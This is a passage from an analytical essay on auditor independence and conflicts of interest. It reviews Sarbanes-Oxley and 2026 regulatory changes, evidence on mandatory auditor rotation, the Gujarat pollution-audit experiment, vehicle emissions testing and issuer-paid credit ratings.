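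Two studies of American auditors support the finding. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used the fact that oversight reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news after oversight began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing public companies after the Act. Those that left tended to be worse than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to get a going-concern warning from the next auditor.

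None of this evidence relies on the PCAOB's own inspection scores, which the KPMG case gave reason to doubt. The published inspection reports may not be much help in choosing an auditor. The Act keeps inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality-control system secret if the firm fixes the faults within 12 months. This gives firms a reason to fix them but hides from clients and investors which firms had problems. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that companies did not seem to treat PCAOB reports as a guide to audit quality, and that the public learned less from them than from the older system in which firms reviewed each other.

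### Why the Act as a whole is hard to judge

Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies of the Act. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, and people close to the process said in surveys that the Act had helped, but Coates and Srinivasan found only weak evidence that the Act caused the improvement. Its direct costs were large and fell hardest on small companies, though they declined over time. Coates and Srinivasan found the research inconclusive on whether the Act discouraged risk-taking or kept companies off American stock markets, and they reached no verdict on whether its benefits exceeded its costs.

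The Act's effect is hard to isolate because most of it applied to nearly every public company at about the same time, leaving few similar companies outside it for comparison. Audits may have improved after 2002 because of the Act, because Andersen's fate frightened the remaining firms, or because investors and prosecutors were paying closer attention. The drop in consulting work also had more than one cause, since Ernst & Young and KPMG had separated from their consulting businesses before the Act passed.

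Researchers have learned most from parts of the law that took effect later for some companies. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the routines that catch errors and fraud, such as a second signature on large payments. It also requires the auditor to attest to that assessment. Companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million got extra years to comply. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies on either side of that threshold and found that compliance led companies to report profits more cautiously, raised audit fees and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies.

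A threshold like this is a measure that companies can game. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found signs that some companies stayed small to keep their exemption, for instance by investing less and paying more to shareholders.

### What regulators are changing in 2026

The auditor's attestation is now the main target. In May 2026 the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* proposed to require it only from companies whose publicly held shares are worth at least $2 billion and that have been reporting for at least 60 months. About 81% of companies would be exempt, though they account for only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares. Exempt companies would still need an ordinary audit, and their managers would still assess their own controls.

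Most of that 81% are already exempt. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal, estimates that it would exempt about 1,600 more companies. That is 58% of those now subject to the requirement, and a little over a quarter of all reporting companies.

The SEC argues that attestation is especially expensive for smaller companies and that lower costs would encourage more of them to go public and stay public. The number of companies filing reports on its domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. The SEC accepts that investors would probably lose some assurance that accounts are reliable, but notes that companies could still buy an attestation voluntarily. However, companies with weak controls have the least reason to buy one.

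Georgiev considers the evidence that compliance costs keep companies private mixed at best, and he doubts that Congress gave the SEC authority to exempt so many companies. He also objects that the 60-month rule would exempt some very large ones. GE Vernova, a power-equipment maker with $144 billion of publicly held shares, would be exempt because it became a separate company too recently. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, blames the decline in listings on the ease of raising money privately. Ho (2026), in *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*, quotes an accountant who pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic would also be exempt from attestation for 60 months after going public.

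Audit firms have a financial reason to defend the attestation requirement. They could lose more than $400 million in fees without it, according to a Financial Times report cited by Umesh (2026) in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*. The client pays for both the attestation and the audit, so both involve the same conflict of interest. Dropping the requirement would reduce how much auditors examine but leave them dependent on the client for their fees. The comment period on the proposal ended in July, although the CFA Institute (2026) noted in September that the SEC was still accepting comments. The proposal was still pending at the end of October.

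The SEC is also reviewing the independence rules. Its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said in May that the PCAOB could revise or rescind the ethics rules it adopted as a stopgap two decades ago, some of which conflict with newer versions. "They don't need their own rules," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). Removing the contradictions is reasonable, but removing the rules altogether would be in some tension with section 103(b) of the Act, in which Congress told the PCAOB to make whatever independence rules are necessary or appropriate. It would also make auditor independence rely more on a single agency.

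Hohl denies that the SEC wants weaker standards, saying in June that "nothing could be further from the truth" (Ho, 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). He argues that the rules need to address private equity investment in accounting firms and the spread of AI in auditing. He also mentioned an audit committee that complained of having no choice of auditor, because only the largest firms can serve a multinational and independence rules exclude some of them. The Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026) sets out his plan to update the staff's guidance, align the PCAOB's rules with the SEC's and then perhaps revise the SEC's own. He expects no proposed rule before 2027, so his denial can't yet be checked against one.

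The PCAOB has already finalized a change to its quality-control standard, QC 1000. The 2024 version required firms with more than 100 public clients to have at least one independent outsider review how they judged their own quality controls. The board voted unanimously in 2026 to remove this requirement. Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that the chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, argued the reviewer would be a poor safeguard because the audit firm would choose, pay and possibly dismiss the reviewer. The argument is sound, but it applies almost as well to auditors, whom their clients choose, pay and dismiss. Logothetis accepted that the safeguard would be stronger if someone independent controlled the reviewer's appointment and pay, but he thought this would be difficult to arrange for private firms.

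The PCAOB's investor advisers wanted to keep the reviewer, and one of them, Jeffrey Mahoney, argued that the board had overestimated the cost. George Botic, a board member who voted for the whole package, was disappointed that it dropped the requirement even for the five firms with more than 500 public clients. The SEC approved the changes on 2 November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026).

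The board that made this decision was largely new. The International Accounting Bulletin reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had removed all but one of its members and that the SEC had cut its budget. Logothetis is a retired auditor who held senior posts at EY (formerly Ernst & Young), one of the firms he now oversees, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August the PCAOB was also planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. These facts don't prove capture by the strict standard of Carpenter and Moss.

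Some changes could instead make oversight stricter. In August the SEC announced a new enforcement unit for accounting fraud and misconduct by auditors, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026). Its head had recently been deputy general counsel of RSM US, an audit firm. Hohl also wants PCAOB inspections to concentrate on each firm's quality-control system, with reviews of individual audits as supporting evidence, which he has said may be tougher on firms. This change would make senior partners more accountable for how their firm works, but it could also mean less attention to individual audits, where KPMG's false improvement appeared.

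## Does replacing auditors at fixed intervals keep them honest?

Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the partner who leads a company's audit and the partner who reviews it to step down after five years, even if nobody has complained about them. This is called partner rotation, and it lets the audit firm stay indefinitely. Firm rotation replaces the whole firm after a fixed number of years.

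Partner rotation did not prevent the Enron scandal. The American accounting profession had adopted a seven-year limit for partners in 1978 (Florio, 2024, *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*), so the limit was already in place when Andersen audited Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act shortened the limit and ordered a study of mandatory firm rotation. In 2003 the General Accounting Office concluded from that study that firm rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to make auditors more independent, given its cost. The PCAOB raised the idea again in 2011 and received 684 comment letters, most of them opposed. It never made a formal proposal, and in 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid mandatory firm rotation.

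Italy has required companies to rotate audit firms since 1975, and the European Union adopted mandatory rotation in 2014. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) sets out the European rules. Listed companies, banks and insurers must change their audit firm after ten years and their lead partner after seven. Member states can let a firm stay for up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or up to 24 if two firms share the work. The rules took effect in 2016, but transitional arrangements let some firms stay until 2024. Some countries, including Austria and South Korea, introduced mandatory firm rotation and then dropped it.

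### What a deadline changes

An auditor that expects to keep a client has future profits to protect, an argument the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo developed in 1981. Changing auditors is expensive and a new auditor has to learn the client's business, so the current auditor can earn more from the client than a competitor could. It loses those extra profits if the client leaves. Lennox (2014), in *Auditor tenure and rotation*, gives the example of an auditor that makes $10 a year from a client and has $100 at stake if it expects to stay for ten years. If it must leave after five years, it has only $50 at stake and therefore less reason to please the client's managers.

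More generally, an auditor in year t of a term of N years, earning a profit of π each year, still has this much to lose:

(N − t) × π

An auditor that earns $10 a year from a client under a ten-year limit has $90 at stake in the first year and nothing in the tenth. In the first section's inequality, firm rotation therefore makes s less negative, but mostly towards the end of the term. The European extension weakens this effect, because an auditor in its tenth year that can win another ten through a public tender has $100 at stake instead of nothing.

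Partner rotation does not change the audit firm's stake, because the firm keeps the client. It does limit the time one partner has to grow close to the client's managers. Because a successor will soon read the files, the partner also has a reason to correct mistakes before handing over. However, a successor from the same firm may be reluctant to expose a colleague. The European Commission gave this risk as one reason for considering firm rotation.

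The main drawback of replacing auditors at fixed intervals is lost knowledge. In one set of interviews, American audit partners said they needed up to three years to understand a new client fully, which is more than half of a five-year term. An auditor who must leave soon also has less reason to keep learning about the client, and the firm may move its best staff to clients it can keep. We therefore need evidence to tell whether auditors are unusually careful or unusually lazy in the final year of a term.

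### What happens when the partner changes?

The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from China, where audit partners must rotate after five years. Since 2006, China's Ministry of Finance has required audit firms to report their listed clients' pre-audit profits. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality*, compared these figures with the published ones to see when an audit had changed a company's reported profits.

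ACCA, an accountants' professional body, reports in *quality audit* (2018) that audits changed the profit figure in 77% of cases in a partner's last year and 75% in the successor's first year, compared with 66% in years unaffected by rotation. Nearly twice as many changes lowered profits as raised them, and the reductions averaged 16.2%.

A change requires both an error in the company's draft and an auditor who insists on correcting it. Rotation shouldn't make the draft any worse, so Lennox and colleagues take the extra changes as a sign of better auditing. Managers might try bolder figures on a new partner, but that wouldn't explain the increase in the old partner's last year. I find the last-year result more revealing because it suggests partners ordinarily let some errors pass that they would correct if a successor were about to review their work.

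Zhang suggested that close personal relationships in Chinese business may encourage collusion between auditors and clients, so the benefit of rotation could be smaller elsewhere. Chinese companies can also partly undo the rotation, because a partner may return after a cooling-off period of two years, compared with five in the United States. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* finds that companies were more likely to get their old partner back if they had faced larger corrections just before the two years ended. Partners who returned also tended to treat their former clients more favourably.

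Studies in the United States have found little benefit from mandatory rotation of audit partners. American audit firms did not have to name their partners until 2017, so Kuang, Li, Sherwood and Whited searched more than 1.3 million company filings and letters for partner changes. They found 171 mandatory rotations between 2003 and 2019. CFO Dive reports that audits did not improve after the rotations, and that there was some evidence of more misstatements in the first year or two.

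Gipper, Hail and Leuz used the PCAOB's own data on 2,385 mandatory rotations at about 3,300 companies between 2008 and 2014. Rotation made little difference to the quality of the accounts. Companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a rotation, but the accounts themselves contained no more misstatements than before. The most likely explanation is that some new partners found errors their predecessors had missed.

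In American firms, incoming partners often shadow outgoing ones before taking over. This preserves knowledge of the client, but it probably also reduces the benefit of a fresh look, because the new partner learns the predecessor's view of the company and meets its managers before becoming responsible for the audit.

A longer series from Australia gives a similar result. Biswas, Carey and Fu (2025), in *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality*, followed 3,192 listed companies from 2004 to 2023, or 25,756 company-years. They found no change in the quality of accruals, the estimated part of profits, either after 1,573 mandatory partner rotations or over the new partner's five years. The measure is rough, and more than two-thirds of the company-years showed a loss, which makes normal accruals harder to estimate.

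The limit may still be useful despite these results. Where every partner must leave after five years, researchers can't observe what a partner would have done in the tenth. If audits are as good in year five as in year one, the limit may be short enough to prevent any decline. Carey and Simnett studied Australian audits from before the limit and found that partners who had stayed more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail. Their clients also more often narrowly beat profit targets. Biswas and colleagues note that the decline was concentrated among smaller audit firms. However, Carey and Simnett found no link between long tenure and unusual accruals.

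### What happens when the whole firm changes?

Italy's system provides a fairly direct test of the fee argument. A company appointed an audit firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice, so in the last three of its nine years the firm could not be renewed again. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2014) found in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* that auditors became more conservative in those last three years, meaning that they allowed less optimistic accounting. In those years, investors also responded to profit announcements as though they trusted the audits more.

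This is what one would expect if the hope of reappointment had been making auditors lenient. But an auditor in its seventh year also knows the client better than it did in its first, and knows that a competitor will soon take over the audit. Any of these could explain the change. Another Italian study, by Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio, found some evidence that accounts were weaker in the first three years after a change of audit firm, even though the new auditors worked longer hours. Auditors' growing knowledge of the client is therefore a plausible part of the explanation.

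Federsel looked for evidence that new auditors examine different things. European auditors must list each audit's "key audit matters", the issues they considered most significant, such as the value of an acquired business. He compared these lists from one year to the next at 1,542 companies in 29 countries between 2018 and 2022.

| What changed that year | Company-years | New matters per report | Average share of matters that were new |
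|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm nor partner | 4,459 | 0.53 | 19% |
| Partner only | 1,089 | 0.62 | 22% |
| Audit firm | 555 | 1.03 | 37% |

After Federsel adjusted for differences between companies, a new audit firm raised the share of new matters by 18 percentage points, while a new partner raised it by only three. A new firm therefore seems to take a fresh look, while a new partner mostly continues the old audit. But a different list of matters isn't necessarily better, because two competent firms could describe the same company differently if they use different methods. Federsel did not test whether the new firms caught more errors.

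The Australian data offer some support for changing firms. After 2,668 changes of audit firm, the quality of accruals was no better in the first year but improved from the second year onwards. These companies chose to change, though, and may have had other reasons to improve their accounts at the same time. In Italy, by contrast, Horton and colleagues found that the benefits of the combined system came entirely from rotating partners rather than firms.

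### Do newcomers pay closer attention?

Restaurant inspection offers a simpler test, because inspectors apply the same rules in every kitchen and restaurants don't choose their inspectors. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) studied inspections in Florida. After adjusting for differences in how strict inspectors were, they found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit.

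They think reported violations rise after a change of inspector most likely because inspectors pay more attention the first time they see a restaurant. An inspector on her second visit has had little time to become friends with the owner, so a drop in reported violations at that point looks more like fading attention than capture. Rotation can therefore be useful even where nobody is corrupt, and a rise in reported violations under a new inspector is weak evidence that the old one was captured.

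A laboratory experiment suggests that the effect of rotating auditors depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. In *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*, Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey paired participants anonymously over a computer network. One participant played a manager, who chose between aggressive and conservative reporting and could make claims about that choice. The other played an auditor, who decided whether to believe the claims and whether to pay for a thorough check. Some pairs stayed together and others rotated.

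In a study by Bowlin and colleagues, rotation helped when auditors had to judge how likely a claim was to be true, because those in long relationships became too trusting. When auditors had to judge how likely a claim was to be false, the rotating auditors trusted too much instead. The researchers explain that familiarity makes people better at finding support for whichever possibility they have in mind. They suggest that telling auditors to look for falsehood may be cheaper than replacing them.

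The experiment randomly assigned people to rotate or stay, which studies of real companies can almost never do. But its auditors fared badly whenever they gave an aggressive report only a low-effort check, so they had no reason to please the manager. The experiment therefore tests how rotation affects misplaced trust, not whether it makes an auditor more willing to risk losing a valuable client.

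### Why do the studies disagree?

Florio reviewed 128 studies of mandatory rotation published between 2000 and 2022. Of these, 43 were favourable, 41 were unfavourable, 33 were neutral, and 11 had different findings for partner and firm rotation. This count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones, and many of the studies included no actual cases of mandatory rotation.

Of the 80 studies that dealt only with firm rotation, 52 came from countries that had never required it. These studies often compared companies that had kept their auditor for a long time with companies that had recently changed. Many found better accounts where the auditor had stayed longer, but this may be because bad accounting leads to short relationships, not because short relationships lead to bad accounting. Lennox points out that companies with bad accounts change auditors more often, either because they look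 for a more lenient one or because their auditor resigns.

Audit quality is also hard to measure. Most studies judge an audit by the company's accruals, but these depend on the managers as well as the auditor, so an honest company can have good accounts even if its auditor is careless. The Chinese records of changes made during audits are more useful because they separate what the managers first reported from what the auditor accepted.

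Only 12 of the 128 studies were mainly about independence, although independence is the usual reason for requiring rotation. Florio finds their results positive overall, and several of the favourable ones used Spanish data. But Spain introduced a nine-year limit in 1988 and abolished it in 1995, two years before it would have forced any company to change auditors. The Spanish studies can therefore show at most how auditors behave when they expect rotation, not what happens when a successor arrives.

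Results also vary between countries that enforced firm rotation. They are more favourable in Brazil and Turkey, while studies in South Korea and Indonesia found that audits got worse under the rule and improved after its repeal. Governments usually impose such rules on every listed company at once, as happened with most of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Lennox proposed introducing firm rotation for only some companies at first, as happened with the auditor's attestation under section 404, so that they could be compared with the rest. The EU did not do this, although its transitional dates varied with how long each auditor had already served.

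A newer review, *Auditor rotation* (Cameran and Pettinicchio, 2026), concludes that mandatory firm rotation has limited or negative effects on audit quality and that partner rotation may be the more balanced choice. I think this is reasonable for large companies. Partner rotation costs less, and the Chinese and early Australian results are some evidence that it prevents harm. The case against firm rotation is less settled, because the European reform is too recent for most research to have captured its full effect.

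### Where rotation is most likely to help

Rotation works best where a replacement can do the job almost immediately. A restaurant inspector who knows the health code can inspect an unfamiliar kitchen on her first morning. An auditor who takes over the audit of a multinational bank may need years to learn where errors could go unnoticed, so checking is weaker for a time after each change. Good records and overlapping terms can shorten that time, but they also pass on some of the predecessor's assumptions.

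Rotation also requires enough competent replacements. In Federsel's sample, 72% of firm changes were from one of the Big Four accounting firms to another. If a company must replace one of these firms and buys consulting services from a second that its auditor would be barred from providing, only two of the four are eligible unless it ends the consulting. Rotation among the outside evaluators of AI companies would face a similar limit if only a few organisations had the necessary skills.

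Most importantly, the new auditor needs to be free of the pressure the old one faced. A city pays a new restaurant inspector the same whatever the restaurant's owner thinks of her, but a new audit firm still depends on the company it audits for its fees, and it has the most future profit to lose at the start of its term. In Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, false reports were common despite a three-year limit on auditing the same plant.

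## What changes when the measured party no longer chooses and pays its measurer?

Plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, although the rules for auditors were strict on paper. Besides the three-year limit, audit teams had to requalify every two years, and the state regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which half of the plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

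### Readings just below the limit

The audits grew out of a lawsuit farmers brought in 1995 over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to hire outside auditors. An auditor had to visit the plant in three seasons of the year, sample its air and water emissions, and send the results to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

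A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about $800. Plants reported paying $480 on average, and both plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, auditors were probably inventing some of the readings.

The researchers sent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements in unannounced backchecks. The legal limit for particulates in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, and 7% above it. The backchecks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

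The cluster alone would not have proved that auditors lied. Plants might have cleaned up just enough to comply, or officials might have set the limit at a level that most plants already met, but then the backchecks would have clustered in the same place. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Reporting a clean plant as barely compliant doesn't help its owner, so part of the problem was that auditors found it cheaper to write down a safe number than to take a measurement.

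Nobody involved trusted the audits. The regulator hardly looked at them, and industry asked the High Court to abolish them, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new four-part system, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

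1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. This covered the cost of honest measurement and left a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which visits the colleges would check.
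4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so average pay stayed the same.

In the first section's inequality, having an outside party assign and pay the measurer raised s and lowered k, and the backchecks raised p. The accuracy bonus raised s further in the second year.

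| Measure | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that backchecks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average gap between audit and backcheck | 0.30 standard deviations too low | about 0.09 too low |

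False reports of compliance fell by about 80% but did not disappear. Auditors in the new system still reported far more plants just below the particulate limit than the backchecks did. Plants also still knew their audit dates in advance, so they could run their filters just for that day. The reform targeted captured auditors and did little to prevent this kind of gaming.

Plants with assigned auditors then polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other group. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a difference of that size would be roughly 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30.

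Most of the fall was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

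### The same auditors, reporting differently

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so each could be compared with itself. The same firm reported readings as compliant 18 percentage points less often at plants it had been assigned than at plants that had hired it. The difference therefore can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest firms.

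This also makes other explanations less likely. If higher income had made firms more scrupulous, or if they had behaved better because researchers were watching, their reports should have improved at all their plants. The result also suggests that these auditors had made a bargain with their clients and did not simply share their outlook. An auditor who shared the plant owners' view of pollution would probably apply it at every plant.

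The comparison is less conclusive for the gap between audits and backchecks within the same firm. That gap improved by 0.15 standard deviations, but with fewer readings the researchers could not rule out chance.

### Which of the four changes worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the reform's parts, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues judged that 473 plants were too few to test each part separately, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee and keep inventing numbers, or share the money with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business whatever the backchecks found. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the cost of sampling would still have a reason to skip it.

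Reporting was already more truthful in the first season, long before the accuracy bonus. When the bonus began, the pollution that assigned auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations after declining through the first year. But the researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of each year, so the bonus was not the only thing that changed. The evidence for the backchecks is weaker. Late in the experiment, the researchers began to backcheck plants that had hired their own auditors, and audit firms that had recently been backchecked reported more accurately at those plants.

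Higher pay alone was probably not enough to make auditors report honestly. The average fee was about $420 higher than under the old system, but taking real readings would have cost an auditor who had been inventing them about $520 more. Many firms therefore had a financial reason to invent readings unless they feared getting caught or hoped to keep their place in the scheme.

### What Gujarat kept

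In 2012, the pollution board's leaders approved a reform with random assignment of auditors, set fees and backchecks by academics, but no accuracy bonus. The High Court, which had created the audit system and had to approve any change to it, did not approve the reform until 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, describes software that has assigned auditors at random across the state since March 2015, so neither officials nor auditors decide who checks which plant. Plants pay for their audits again, but at a fixed price.

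3ie found that by 2019 officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to do the backchecks, which would have repeated the measurements. None of the officials gave a reason, but 3ie suggests that the cause may have been a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General later reviewed audit reports on 26 industrial sites for 2017–2019. Its *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, confirms that the board was still assigning auditors every year. But only six of the 26 reports gave the total amount of air pollution from a site, and five of those were wrong because the auditors had not converted their units. Some readings also did not match the board's own inspections or the sites' continuous monitors. The board had not asked the auditors about the missing figures,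 and the public could not see the reports. The state government replied that the legal limits apply to concentrations, not totals, but said it had told auditors to calculate totals in future.

These faults look more like carelessness than favours to the plants, and random assignment doesn't prevent carelessness. Backchecks and a bonus for accuracy might, but Gujarat left both out. The national auditor did not repeat the researchers' measurements, so we can't tell from its review how often auditors now report a dirty plant as clean.

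Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the Gujarat model, but as of 2019 they still let plants certify their own compliance. The national government then issued its own rules, partly because 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

The Environment Audit Rules of India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of auditors and forbid them to have other financial ties to the sites they audit. But the rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, which seems to let a company hire an auditor directly for some jobs. If so, an auditor randomly assigned to a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and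 do not provide for random backchecks.

### A fixed price is not enough

New York State sets the price of a vehicle emissions test, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, but drivers choose the testing station. Most stations also repair cars, so keeping a driver happy can be worth far more than the test fee. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost more than $2,200 a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

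Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Each additional station within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points, after adjustment for the cars' make, age and mileage. Because only 7% of cars failed, each extra rival meant that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. Some stations had more than ten rivals within that distance.

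To test whether cars in areas with many stations were cleaner in ways the data don't record, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 stations that serviced only their own fleets, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Competition also had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch stations, and a larger effect on models whose results were easier to manipulate. New stations, which had not yet built up a clientele, were the most likely to become more lenient in response to competition.

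Undercover investigations elsewhere had found few bribes to individual inspectors, most of whom earn an hourly wage. The station as a business gains from leniency, so a rule against bribing its staff would not remove its incentive to be lenient. New York audited every station at least once in 2010 and revoked 66 licences, but this enforcement did not remove the incentive either.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarises research which found that competition generally deters corporate misconduct, and that companies caught misbehaving lost ground to their rivals only where they faced competitive pressure. The effect of competition probably depends on who the misconduct harms. Customers may leave a company that mistreats them, but the driver of a polluting car benefits from a dishonest emissions test, while the pollution harms other people.

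### When borrowers began to pay for their ratings

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors in the US bond market used to pay for ratings. In 1970, Moody's began to charge the companies that issue bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors still paid S&P.

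Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began to charge them too, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference vanished. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this increase lowered a bond's interest rate by 0.1 percentage points. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in high fees or had weaker credit, where the issuer had more to offer the agency or more to gain from a higher rating.

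*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reinterprets the increase in ratings as a sign of better information, because a company that pays an agency may also show it private documents. In that study, after agencies started charging issuers, their ratings predicted default more accurately and promptly, relative to those of agencies paid by investors. Better information and the conflict of interest may both have raised ratings. Private information could explain why ratings predicted default better, and even why they changed most for weaker borrowers, whose prospects are harder to judge from outside. It is less clear why it should have raised ratings for issuers likely to pay high fees.

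Later evidence also suggests a conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Griffin and Tang, who found that a rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn's finding that ratings rose when a third agency entered the bond market, much as pass rates rose when testing stations had more rivals.

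Defenders of issuer-paid ratings point out that even in the crisis of 2008–2009, mortgage securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, uses this result to argue that issuer-paid ratings give investors a better signal than the alternatives. The ranking is useful, but it does not rule out inflated ratings, because an agency that raised every rating by one grade would still have put the securities in the right order.

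In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge up front, so that an issuer could no longer hold back payment until it liked the result. Congress came close to requiring assignment in 2010, when the Senate voted for an amendment by Al Franken to have a board assign agencies to rate new complex securities. In the final Dodd-Frank Act, Congress instead ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea. The commission published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion the following year, but did not set up an assignment system.

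### The case for letting the client choose

In every market for outside audits that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Having the audited party choose and pay its auditor has advantages. A company can choose an auditor who understands its business, competition keeps the price down, and the company bears the cost instead of the taxpayer. An auditor might also protect its reputation for honesty because that reputation lets it charge more. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat, but it was not enough to keep auditors there honest.

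A bad match between auditor and client is a serious risk when the work is specialised. The Gujarat experiment reduced this risk by drawing only from certified firms, and the plants were fairly similar, since most made textiles. A multinational bank would need a smaller pool of auditors and a longer assignment. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where an auditor has to learn a client's books. A long term is less dangerous if the client has no say in renewing it, though it still gives the two sides time to become friends.

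An agency may also learn less from a company that has not hired it. The law can make up for some of this lost access. India's 2025 rules let auditors enter a site, take samples and demand documents, but only when a government body has assigned the audit. Compelling a company to explain its plans candidly is harder, and such explanations may have improved issuer-paid ratings.

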